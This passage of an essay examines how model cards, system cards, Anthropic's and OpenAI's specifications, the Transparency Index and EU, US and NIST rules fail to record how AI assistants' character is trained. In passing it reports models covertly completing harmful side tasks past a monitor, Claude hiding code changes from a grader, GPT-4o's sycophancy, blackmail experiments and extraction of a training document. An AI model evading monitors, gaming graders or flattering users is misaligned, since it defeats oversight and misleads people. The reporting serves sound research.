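- An optional section at the end takes anything else, including "lessons learned".

None of these fields is meant for the assistant's intended character, and the template has no field for the order of the training stages, the system prompt or the chat template. Its optional "Training Procedure" section covers only how the author prepared the data and the speed, duration and size of the training.

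Suppose Maiya and colleagues filled in this form for the humorous version of Llama from *Open Character Training*. The optional link to Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B would identify the starting model exactly. They could quote the humorous constitution in the model description and mention the 12,000 introspective transcripts under training data. But they could also complete the form by writing only that they had fine-tuned Llama on synthetic conversations and linking the dataset. OpenAI's goblins, a verbal habit that came from a reward, would be harder to record. The nearest field is an optional one for the model's architecture and objective, and few authors would think to list a verbal habit there.

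Toma and colleagues instruct their software to write "Not available." in any section of the template for which a card has no information, so the reader can see the gap. If a card has information that fits no section, the software moves it to "Additional Information" at the end. The template has no section for character training, so a sentence about it would end up in "Additional Information", and if the card's author never wrote one, nothing in the card would show that it was missing.

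Their second program writes a new card from a model's files and papers. Over half of its 48 test cards were entirely correct. The papers affected the cards' quality most. Configuration and tokenizer files, where developers often keep the chat template, made little difference. Such a program could save authors a lot of work, but it can only gather information that someone has already written down.

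Model cards and system cards often say little about character training. Toma and colleagues looked at the thousand most popular models on Hugging Face and found 926 cards in English. Only 231 of these had at least 1,000 words, excluding code.

### What Anthropic fills in

Anthropic condenses its system cards into summaries with fixed rows. The summaries it published on its Transparency Hub in October include one for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was released in September (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares that summary with the Hugging Face template on the seven facts.

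| Fact a study needs | Place in the Hugging Face template | Anthropic's summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training stages and starting model | Optional link to the starting model, no field for stages | Partly stated: pretraining, then "substantial post-training" |
| Governing text | None | Partly stated: "the values described in Claude's constitution", without a version |
| Trained answers about the self | None | Absent |
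| Source and density of relevant data | One or two sentences on all training data | Partly stated: kinds of source, such as "synthetic data generated by other models", without amounts or stages |
| System prompt and chat template | None | Partly stated: the claude.ai prompt "directs Claude to engage even-handedly", without its text |
| Identity of the checkpoint | Version, within the model description | Partly stated: product name and month of release |
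| Access to earlier checkpoints | Optional link to the starting model | Absent |

"Absent" means only that a fact is missing from the summary; it may still be in the full card. The generality of the partial answers is more informative. Anthropic wrote the same two sentences about training methods for Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, changing only the model's name, so those sentences can't explain any difference between the models.

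Anthropic tested whether its models could secretly carry out a harmful side task while doing an assigned job, with an automated monitor watching. When the monitor could not read the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one test and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. According to Anthropic, Haiku's rate was lower partly because it often declined to try and partly because the monitor caught most of its attempts. The refusals might come from different training, or a less capable model might behave differently after the same training. The description of training does not help decide between these explanations, because it is worded the same way for both models.

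The wording also seems stable over time. Anthropic released two more models in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews their system card and discusses its opening part under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary".

The same release shows why a product name does not identify a checkpoint. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic explains in one sentence that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable adds strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. A researcher who found that the two answered a questionnaire differently would therefore have to look at the safeguards and system prompts before concluding that they had different personalities.

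The row on training data is less helpful because it covers pretraining and post-training together. "Synthetic data" could mean programming exercises or thousands of documents about what Claude is like. Claude's training data includes at least some documents of this second kind, as Kutasov and colleagues described in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic has published this information in a research paper but left it out of its summaries, so secrecy can't fully explain the omission. A link to the paper would supply some of the missing details.

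For Ai2's Olmo models, researchers can work out many of the seven facts from the released training materials, however short the card is.

### Measured, intended and trained character

Model cards and system cards contain a good deal about character but little about character training. Some statements report how the model behaved in a test, and others describe how the developer wants it to behave. Only a few explain how the developer tried to produce that behavior, and researchers need those most when studying where a trait came from.

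Anthropic's summary of Sonnet 5.5 reports the most measurements. To test political even-handedness, Anthropic gave the model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same thing from opposite political sides, and another Claude model graded the answers. When accessed directly, Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% for treating both sides alike, compared with 86.2% for Sonnet 5. Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had an AI model check them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery and false claims to have finished a task. Sonnet 5.5 did better than its predecessor on seven of them.

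These are measurements of a persona in all but name, and they are useful. Anthropic also ran the political test both with and without the claude.ai system prompt. Besides even-handedness, the grader recorded how often the model acknowledged other points of view:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access, no added instructions | 45.7% | 41.4% | −4.3 points |
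| claude.ai, with its system prompt | 52.9% | 60.2% | +7.3 points |

The system prompt affects whether the newer model acknowledges opposing views more or less often than the older one. A researcher who saw only the first row would conclude that training had made Claude slightly less inclined to acknowledge them, and one who saw only the second would conclude the opposite. Anthropic names one relevant instruction in the prompt, but readers need the full prompts for both models to judge how much of the seven-point gain comes from the instructions. The prompt may have changed between the two models, or the newer model may follow the same prompt more closely.

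Statements of intended character are shorter. The main one is in the row on training, where Anthropic writes that the model went through post-training "with the goal of making it an effective assistant" whose behaviour matches the constitution. Nearly all of that sentence describes the goal, and Anthropic adds only that post-training was substantial. A developer could truthfully write the same sentence about almost any mixture of demonstrations, preferences and rewards.

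The honesty section contains one of the few concrete facts about training. During some training exercises, Anthropic saw Claude hide code changes from the automated grader in order to pass. Anthropic then gave models the records of these sessions and asked them to summarize the work, in a request that didn't mention the hidden changes. Sonnet 5.5 disclosed the changes 96.2% of the time. This measures how candid the finished model is about such behaviour. The summary omits details that a researcher studying the origin of that candour would also want: how often the concealment earned a reward, whether Anthropic removed those sessions from training, and whether it trained the model to admit to the concealment afterwards.

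A reader who mistakes a stated aim for an account of training may take the test results for effects of that training. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on most of the honesty tests but worse on MASK, a public test of whether a model under pressure will say something it believes to be false. Neither result shows much about the training, because the summary does not link any particular training to either of them. A reader who takes the better scores as evidence that training towards the constitution worked should also count the MASK result as evidence against that.

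Anthropic can make such links internally. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes a test of how well the model could plan and run a covert influence campaign. The company tested a "helpful-only variant" with reduced safety training, because a refusal by the released model would have hidden what it was able to do. Comparing the two versions separates what the model can do from what it has been trained not to do, just as Šekrst's comparison of OLMo 2 checkpoints separated the effects of two training stages. The method would work equally well for testing whether a model's calm or its uncertainty about consciousness was there before character training, but that requires access to both versions.

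### The Mythos Preview passage

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model from 2026, comes closer to what a psychologist needs. It states that character training often directly instils psychological traits in Claude, such as emotional security, psychological safety and resilience. It then reports an objection from Mythos Preview, which had remarked that people normally develop such traits by reflecting on events in their own lives and expressed concern that traits instilled directly would be less robust.

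Even this short passage changes how a researcher should interpret questionnaire answers. Suppose a Claude model firmly rejects the statement "Small setbacks can feel like disasters to me", an item from the Pinocchio Inventory. Given the passage, the researcher should first consider that Anthropic trained Claude to be resilient. Without it, they might attribute the answer to the model's size, a general effect of post-training, or calm people in the pretraining text. A low neuroticism score on a Big Five questionnaire needs the same caution.

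The passage leaves unclear how far this explanation applies, partly because "often" doesn't identify which models Anthropic means. More importantly, the passage doesn't name the training method, which affects how to interpret a self-report. If, for example, Anthropic trained the model on sentences stating that Claude is resilient, the questionnaire answer may simply repeat them. If it trained the model on examples of Claude handling failure calmly, the answer is at least a generalization from behaviour to self-description, which is a more interesting finding. The passage also omits the training stage and the amount of data.

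The model's objection can't fill the gap, because it is also a self-report. Anthropic trains Claude on documents about Claude, and a base model's training data includes a lot of writing about how people develop emotional security. Either could lead the model to argue fluently that instilled traits are fragile, whether or not they are. Testing whether a persona survives an instruction to drop it, as Maiya and colleagues did, is a better way to investigate this than asking the model.

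As disclosure, though, the passage is a good example for other cards. In it, Anthropic names the traits and states outright that they came from training, without revealing anything a competitor could copy.

### What the Transparency Index counts

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023, shows most clearly how other companies compare. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69, which the project's website rounds to 41 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The website presents this December 2025 edition as the current one. The version published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues,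 2026) has the same title and is not a new edition.

The fall of 17 points probably exaggerates how much more secretive companies became, because the test also became harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged. In earlier years a company could earn a point for any clear description of what its model can do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimized during post-training. Companies also cooperated less. Fourteen submitted reports in 2024 but only seven did in 2025, when Wan and colleagues compiled reports for the other six from public information. Still, some of the decline was real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it used for training, but no longer did so in 2025.

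Four of the indicators make up a group called "model behavior policy", the part of the index closest to character:

- whether the company discloses which model behaviours it permits, restricts and prohibits;
- whether it discloses the response characteristics it wants;
- whether it discloses the default system prompt for at least one distribution channel;
- whether users can see the intermediate tokens, the text a reasoning model produces before its answer.

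The first two indicators concern intended character, the third concerns an instruction that shapes character without training, and the fourth concerns what the user can observe. A company can earn all four points without disclosing anything about how it trained the character. The table compares these results with those for two groups of indicators that do concern training. Data acquisition covers where the training data came from. Data properties covers the data's size, its composition, and whether outsiders can examine or reproduce it. The figures are percentages of the available points.

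| Company and model | Model behaviour policy | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 100 | 92 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 75 | 33 | 0 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 75 | 33 | 20 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 75 | 17 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 75 | 17 | 20 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 75 | 8 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
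| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 50 | 58 | 40 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 50 | 17 | 20 |
| Midjourney, V7 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 67 | 31 | 15 |

Most developers of the best-known assistants tell the public how their models should behave but disclose very little about the data used to train that behaviour. xAI is the extreme case, scoring three of the four points for behaviour policy and none for data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba publish their models' weights but score nearly as low on data as the closed developers. The models in the table are from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the results show a pattern rather than the current state of each company's documents.

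The index also has indicators for whether a company discloses all the stages of training and the purpose of each. About half the companies earned these points, fewer than in earlier editions. Anthropic earned every point for behaviour policy, but Wan and colleagues' figures imply that it earned none for training stages or objectives. It scored at most 3 of the 34 points for everything that goes into building a model, and its 25% score on the 12 data acquisition points accounts for all 3.

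Some other indicators would help a psychologist if companies satisfied them. One covers the instructions given to the people who write training data, which are as much a governing text here as a constitution is. Another covers the models that a model was derived from, including any teacher model. Two more, a change log and a versioning protocol, help identify the checkpoint. Every company has a change log, but Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI disclose no versioning protocol, so users may not know whether they are still testing the same model.

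The questions about post-training cover capabilities and safety. Seven companies list the capabilities they optimized for in post-training, and eight list the measures they took against risks. A warm manner, a habit of hedging about consciousness or a particular meaning of "I" is not a capability and is usually not a safety measure, so it may appear on neither list. Since companies can produce these lists, they could produce a similar list of the traits they trained for with about the same effort.

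IBM earned 95 points on the index, including every point for what goes into building a model, but a company with a score that high could still leave out the data that matter most to a persona. For several kinds of data, the index credits a company for naming its five largest sources by volume. Data that shape character can be very small, as with OLMo 2's instruction mixture and Hao and Ho's dialogues, so a company could accurately name its five largest sources of synthetic data and omit the set that describes the assistant. Asking about volume makes sense for copyright or environmental impact, but disclosure about a persona needs to cover what the data contain.

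### What the Transparency Atlas leaves out

Comparing cards is also difficult because developers use different names for the same things. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and the documentation of five leading models: Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. It found 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. A researcher looking for character training would have to know whether the developer had put it under fine-tuning, alignment, safety, model behaviour or welfare.

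Mamirov and colleagues also briefly describe what each of the five developers emphasizes. For GPT-5, they highlight OpenAI's extensive safety evaluations, including tests for deception and sycophancy. For Claude 4.5, they highlight Anthropic's investigations of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended), interpretability studies and assessments of the model's welfare. Meta covers fine-tuning in some detail, Google describes training data and architecture, and xAI concentrates on refusals and resistance to attack. These descriptions are only a line or two long, so they can't show whether a card includes a particular training fact. But most of the items listed for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are tests of a model that already has its character.

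Their remedy is a common form with a score. It has eight sections, weighted towards safety. Safety evaluations carry 25% of the score, critical risks such as biological weapons 20%, and data 15%. (They write that the form has 23 subsections, but the published list contains 36.) The entries closest to persona are sycophancy (2%), deception (4%) and refusals (1%). All three are part of safety evaluations, so they give credit for measuring behaviour. No entry covers post-training, intended character or the system prompt. A developer could complete the whole form and record none of the facts about character training that a psychologist needs, except perhaps in a general description of the training data.

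The choice of entries has a large effect on how open a company appears. xAI reaches about 80% on this form, among the best results, but it scored 14 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index and shared last place. The two projects assessed different models and counted different things, so both figures could be right. Because this form has no entry for post-training, a score of 80% is no evidence that a developer has documented it.

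Automated tools that read these documents may miss statements about character training. In the Atlas, a search tool collects the evidence and three language models vote on whether each entry is detailed, mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3. Wan and colleagues ran a software agent alongside their own team on six companies. The agent often found scattered information that the team had missed, especially about policies and products. It did worse on data, computing power and training methods, where it missed up to eight indicators per company that the team had found and added at most one. Wan and colleagues think this is because such facts tend to sit deep inside a few long documents, which someone has to read closely. Character training, when a developer mentions it at all, is likely to be that kind of fact. In the Mythos Preview card, for example, the statement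 about it is a single sentence leading up to something the model said.

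## What behaviour specifications and disclosure rules add

Behaviour specifications supply the governing text, one of the seven facts that model cards and system cards leave out or only mention. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the Model Spec and Claude's constitution, respectively, and placed them in the public domain. Some laws and codes of practice now also call for developers to document how they want their models to behave or how they trained them, although often only a regulator sees the documentation.

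### What a specification records

The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of instructions to the assistant, each with a level of authority. Nobody can override the root rules in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change the system rules. Companies that build on the model can override one set of defaults, and users can override another. Guidelines have the least authority, and even hints from the context can override them. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to suspend the guideline against swearing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone and style are guidelines, while truthfulness and objectivity should change only when someone explicitly asks.

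This ranking can change how a researcher interprets a result. Suppose a study finds that ChatGPT's warmth varies with the wording of a questionnaire while its factual claims stay the same. Anyone who has read the Spec would first consider whether OpenAI intended this difference before treating it as a discovery about model personality, perhaps that values are more stable than manner.

OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and leaves out the training recipe because the recipe may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. It says different aspects of behaviour, including personality, often require different techniques, but doesn't name the one it uses for personality. The public text may also omit some details of the internal policies, though OpenAI says the text is fully consistent with the behaviour it intends.

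Even a close match between a model and its specification doesn't show that the specification produced the behaviour. OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its current models. When training teaches a model something inconsistent with the text, the company may change either the model or the text, so a trait can be older than the sentence that describes it. An instruction can also become unnecessary. The Spec advised earlier models to show their work before answering hard calculations, but OpenAI says its models now learn this through reinforcement learning.

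### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, gives more information about training than OpenAI's text does. The table compares the two texts on four points.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the text in training | OpenAI trains models towards its principles, but doesn't specify how much of the text itself they see | Anthropic uses the text in training and has Claude generate training data from it |
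| Stages | Not stated | "Various stages", without names |
| Models covered | Those behind OpenAI's products, including its API | Mainline, general-access Claude models, but not some specialized ones |
| The model's consciousness and feelings | Reportedly, the model should express uncertainty about its consciousness | Anthropic states its own uncertainty and its hopes for how Claude will approach the question |

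OpenAI describes people as the Spec's primary audience, while Anthropic wrote the constitution primarily for Claude. If a model trains on a document's text, its self-descriptions may repeat the document's wording and reasons as well as its rules. OpenAI mentions deliberative alignment, a technique that teaches a model the text of safety policies and trains it to reason from them. OpenAI therefore probably trains some of its models on some specification text, but outsiders can't tell whether that includes the passages about personality.

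Anthropic's announcement lists four kinds of training data that Claude uses the constitution to produce: material that helps a model learn and understand the constitution, conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. The announcement doesn't match these to training stages. *Teaching Claude Why* comes closer by describing a sequence of training on documents, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a reader needs both publications to reconstruct even an outline of the training process.

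Neither the announcement nor the matching passage of the constitution (Askell et al.) names the specialized models that don't fully fit the text. It is also unclear whether the label "general-access" covers Claude Mythos 5.2, a restricted-access version of the model that the public uses as Fable 5.2. A list of model names would be clearer.

The Model Spec's guidance on consciousness has changed. Diacoumis, summarizing a forum post by Rob Long, reports that OpenAI used to have its models deny being conscious and now encourages them to express uncertainty. If this second-hand account is right, a researcher who compares older and newer ChatGPT models could mistake a change of policy for a change in the models' insight into themselves. Similarly, if Claude and ChatGPT both hedge about consciousness, their agreement is weak evidence about AI systems in general, because both developers asked for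 hedging.

The constitution also affects how to interpret tests designed for people. Askell and colleagues write that encouraging Claude to embrace certain human-like qualities may be actively desirable. If Claude then gets a human-like profile on a personality questionnaire, that may be because Anthropic aimed for it.

A researcher needs the right version of the specification for all these comparisons. OpenAI dates its versions, and its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced another in December, with principles for users aged 13 to 17. But a model's release date doesn't identify the version used to train it, because training can lag behind the specification. The developer would have to name the version in the model's card. Anthropic's summary of Sonnet 5.5 doesn't name one.

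### The soul document

Anthropic had not published the text governing Claude Opus 4.5 when it released the model in late November 2025. Soon afterwards, Richard Weiss got the model to produce a long description of Claude's core values. The description was not in the system prompt, so the model had either learned it in training or made it up. Willison's blog post *Claude's new constitution* (2026) reports that Weiss called the text the soul document, that Amanda Askell quickly confirmed Anthropic had used it in training, and that the company published the full constitution on 21 January 2026.

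For about two months, people used and tested Opus 4.5 without an official copy of the text that had shaped it. Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles. A psychologist who tested the model in December and relied on that list could have mistaken the model's detailed, consistent account of its values for something that had emerged by itself.

The January text may not be the one used to train Opus 4.5 either. Weiss recovered roughly 14,000 tokens, while the published constitution has over 35,000. His copy may have been incomplete, or Anthropic may have expanded the text after training the model. A study that cites the January constitution as Opus 4.5's governing text therefore assumes that the text was not expanded after training.

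Weiss's discovery also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. A text that a model recites about itself is another self-report, and models can invent plausible documents. The recited text became good evidence about training only when Askell confirmed it.

### Intention, training and result

A specification records only what the developer intended. The training and the resulting model can depart far from that intention, as happened in April 2025, when GPT-4o began flattering users excessively after an update.

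OpenAI's Model Spec of that month made the company's intention clear by telling the assistant to avoid sycophancy, but in training the company gave too much weight to some feedback signals. *SpecEval* (2025), which audits models against their developers' specifications, notes that OpenAI gave this explanation but did not disclose more about its behaviour tests until much later.

A researcher who had only the Spec would have predicted the opposite of what GPT-4o did. One who had only the test results would have seen the flattery but could have attributed it to preference training in general or to a deliberate choice by OpenAI. Finding the cause required knowing how OpenAI had weighted the feedback.

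OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Spec:

- Training may lag behind changes to the text.
- It may accidentally teach something that contradicts the text.
- It can't cover every situation that comes up in real use.
- A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

These reasons affect a study differently. For example, a lag should disappear in the next model, but a model that learned the right answers for the wrong reasons may pass every test that resembles its training.

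OpenAI also measures how well its models follow the Spec. In one test, the model has instructions to answer only with a single haiku, and the user then asks for three. A grading model receives a short rubric stating that only a single haiku complies. The grader could in theory use the Spec alone, but OpenAI found that rubrics make the grading more accurate. Compliance has improved over successive models, though OpenAI acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer policies. These scores compare a model's behaviour with the Spec, so they can't show which training brought the two closer.

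### What the EU Code requires

In the European Union, a developer may have to write a specification even if it never publishes one. The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet the Act's duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for these models, commits each signatory to send a Model Report to the AI Office, which supervises such models for the Commission. The experts who led the drafting expected the duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

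Under Measure 7.1, point 4, the report has to specify how the company intends the model to operate. This includes:

- the principles the model should follow;
- how it should prioritize different kinds of principles and instructions;
- the topics on which it should refuse instructions;
- the system prompt.

All four items describe intentions or instructions. Point 1 of the same measure covers training. It calls for a high-level description of how the company developed the model, including the training method and data, and how these differ from those of its other models. That comparison could be valuable because Anthropic's public summaries describe the training of three Claude models in the same words.

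Point 4 does not specify how much detail a principle needs, or which system prompt counts when a company uses several. Chan (2026), of the research institute GovAI, proposes a detailed reading in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. He bases his answers to both questions on the purpose of the duty, which he takes to be helping the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards fit the systemic risks of its model.

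He has two arguments for this. First, specifications contain information about safeguards. Some developers train on them, and a specification is also the baseline against which a company recognizes a problem, as when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. Second, the specification is part of the Model Report, whose stated purpose is to inform the AI Office about the model and the handling of its risks. From this purpose Chan derives four criteria:

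1. **Significant intended behaviour.** The specification includes every principle, priority and refusal topic that could significantly affect systemic risk. An earlier version of Claude's constitution, for instance, had no principles on autonomy, which matters for the risk of losing control of a model.
2. **Thorough principles.** Each principle has enough detail to settle questions that matter for risk. A rule against helping people obtain chemical or biological weapons leaves open whether the model may give general facts about them.
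3. **Significant conflicts.** The company explains what the model should do when important principles or instructions conflict, such as honesty and the duty to withhold dangerous information. Covering every conflict would be too much work. Chan counts more than 30 principles in the Model Spec and over 800 possible conflicts between pairs of them. (Thirty principles form only 435 pairs, so he may be counting each pair twice.)
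4. **All system prompts.** The company supplies the prompt for each of its own products that uses the model, but not those of outside companies that build on it.

Read literally, point 4 is broader than the first of these criteria. It refers to how the company intends the model to operate, not only where risk is involved, so one could argue that a signatory has to report every principle, including those on humour. But under the Code's recitals, signatories should interpret all commitments in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and keep the level of detail proportionate to that risk. Chan's reading therefore seems more likely, although it is a researcher's proposal and doesn't bind the AI Office.

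### Persona facts under the Code

On Chan's reading, whether a persona fact belongs in the specification depends on how it could affect systemic risk. A principle about accepting shutdown clearly belongs because it concerns control over the model. Political neutrality probably belongs too, since Chan argues that instructing Grok to stay non-partisan could reduce the risk of manipulation. Including a warm manner or an intended answer about feelings is much harder to justify.

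Hao and Ho's experiment complicates this division. A developer might reasonably file dialogues about the meaning of "I" under style or philosophy, yet training on them changed models' choices about deletion and successors. If the effect also occurs in production models, what a developer teaches a model about its identity is relevant to the risk of losing control and should appear in the report. A company could still dispute this on the present evidence.

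The rules on safeguards may cover more training than point 4 does. Signatories describe all their safety mitigations in the Model Report and keep a more detailed description that the AI Office can request. A company that relies on training with documents and stories to prevent blackmail by its model, as in the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, would have to describe that training as a mitigation, even though it is also character training. The rule would not cover character training meant only to make a model pleasant.

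Signatories also have to update the report if they have reason to believe that a change has materially undermined their case that the risks are acceptable. The European Commission gives the example of further post-training that materially changes a model's propensities. If a signatory makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish updating the report, with a version number and a log of what changed, before it releases the changed model. Training that only made an assistant more cheerful would probably not qualify, so a persona could change several times between reports.

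Most researchers will never see the report. The AI Office receives it unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and companies may remove sensitive commercial information from it. The summary must cover the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but it need not include the specification or the account of training. Psychologists therefore benefit mainly indirectly. Signatories will already have had to write down some of the missing facts, which weakens the objection that recording them is too much work.

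The Code's separate chapter on transparency includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers more companies because it isn't limited to models with systemic risk. In the section on training, a provider describes in general terms the main stages and methods, the key design choices and their rationale, and what it designed the model to optimize for. A provider could mention a persona under the last item, but it could also answer with a phrase about helpfulness. The section on data covers its type, its origin and how the provider selected it. Providers give the description of training to the AI Office and national authorities on request, so researchers don't get the information through this form either.

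### Published system prompts

System prompts are the exception, because some companies already publish them. According to Chan, as of March 2026 xAI had published the prompts for Grok 4's API, its chat assistant and its assistant on X. Anthropic had published those for Claude's web, Android and iOS apps but not for its API, which presumably has none. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not published theirs.

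If Anthropic has published the claude.ai prompts for both Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, readers can check whether the wording changed, which could help explain the results of the political test.

Published text isn't always the text in use. Chan mentions routine updates and unauthorized changes, such as those around Grok 4's antisemitic posts. He suggests that the AI Office compare submitted prompts with ones that outsiders have extracted, while treating the extracted ones with caution. The uncertainty also applies to the API, because OpenAI states in the Model Spec that it may insert system messages into API conversations and that the companies using the API may not know of them. A researcher who sends only a questionnaire therefore can't be sure that the model received nothing else.

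### American disclosure rules

US rules cover parts of post-training. California's AB 2013, from 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, and it counts fine-tuning as training. The summary must include the sources of the datasets, the approximate number of data points and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers can choose whether to explain what the synthetic data was for. Dialogues that teach an assistant what it is would fall under the law, but a developer could disclose them simply by mentioning synthetic conversations in general terms.

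California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish transparency reports that include the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. None of these items describes post-training.

In federal procurement, a July 2025 executive order on ideological bias in AI comes closer to addressing character. It covers partisan or ideological judgements that a vendor deliberately builds into a language model. The vendor can disclose them through the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documentation, and agencies should avoid demanding weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable. The order left the details to later guidance and to contracts. This approach has the same weakness that the GPT-4o case exposed, because a specification that calls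 for neutrality isn't evidence that training produced a neutral model. The disclosure also goes to the agency that buys the model, with no duty to publish it.

### The NIST draft

The most detailed form for training facts is in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in July as a starting point for an international standard. The templates are voluntary, and the resulting documents are meant for the public. A general template comes with a more detailed "default profile", which marks each field as required, recommended or optional, sometimes depending on the circumstances. The table shows where the seven facts would fit.

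| Fact a study needs | Closest place in the NIST draft | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training stages and starting model | Training protocol; lineage | Optional |
| | Stage at which each dataset was used | Recommended if training had several stages |
| Governing text | Guidelines for the people who annotate a dataset | Recommended |
| Trained answers about the self | None | – |
| Source and density of relevant data | Data sources | Recommended |
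| | Size of each dataset | Optional |
| | Method and share of synthetic data | Recommended if there is any |
| System prompt and chat template | No field for the prompt; the template could go under the inputs a model expects | Recommended, as part of the model's design |
| Identity of the checkpoint | Version identifier | Recommended if outsiders have access |
| | Cryptographic signature | Optional |
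| Access to earlier checkpoints | None | – |

Amironesei and Dunietz mention post-training under "Training Protocol" and give the example of training a model to refuse harmful requests. Character training would fit in the same field, but a developer who followed the example might describe only the refusal training.

The rules for datasets are more promising. A developer who documents the training data should make a separate entry for each use of a dataset, so even a small fine-tuning set would be listed separately. The OLMo 2 instruction data to which Šekrst traced the chatbot formula would have had its own entry, with the training stage and perhaps the size. Readers would still need to find out what the conversations taught the model to say about itself.

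The draft also allows for datasets that a developer can't disclose. The developer should still describe the characteristics that readers are likely to need, as far as its own objectives permit. That condition is generous to the developer, but the draft does at least separate describing data from releasing it, which developers often treat as one decision.

The draft has no field for the system prompt because it defines a model as its architecture and parameters. Amironesei and Dunietz left documentation of whole AI systems to future work because they consider it less mature. This is awkward for research on personas, since the same weights can give different answers under different prompts. The cryptographic signature would identify a checkpoint more precisely than any product name, but outsiders could check it directly only where they can download the weights.

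Under the draft, any interested party may write its own profile, so researchers wouldn't have to wait for NIST to add the missing fields. A profile can add fields and make optional ones required, as long as it doesn't contradict the general template. Psychologists who study models could write one that requires the training protocol and adds a field for answers about itself that a model was trained to give, though they would still have to persuade developers to use it.

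## What conference and journal checklists ask about the model under study

Researchers don't control what developers document, but their own conferences and journals decide what authors must report, many of them through reproducibility checklists. Neither the checklist used by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, nor the one used by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) includes a question about how the model under study got its character. This omission stems from the checklists' original purpose.

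### The original purpose

In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility programme consisting of a code submission policy, a challenge in which participants tried to repeat published results, and a checklist for authors. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the problems behind it: missing training data, incomplete descriptions of the model or its training, missing or faulty code, vague metrics, misused statistics, selective reporting and exaggerated conclusions. Authors could fix nearly all of these themselves, because their experiments typically consisted of training their own models.

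NeurIPS encouraged authors to share code, and expected it only for accepted papers, by the final version. At submission, about 40% of authors stated that they had provided code, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers, or roughly 29% of all submissions. Pineau and colleagues saw a growing share of papers link to code, but other conferences and journals were adopting similar policies at the time, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth was due to the NeurIPS policy.

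Some industry researchers had worried that a code policy would expose proprietary software, but most papers with industry authors reported having provided code by the final version. Although code for a single paper is much less sensitive than a commercial assistant's training data, the example shows that objections based on secrecy can weaken once disclosure becomes normal.

The ACL conferences followed with their own checklist in 2020. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* of 2021 covers the authors' model, source code, computing infrastructure, running time, number of parameters and validation results. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 anonymous responses to the ACL checklist. After the checklist appeared, authors more often reported efficiency, validation performance, summary statistics and hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose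 before training. This before-and-after comparison can't prove that the checklist caused the increase, but it suggests that authors report more when asked for facts they have.

### The current wording

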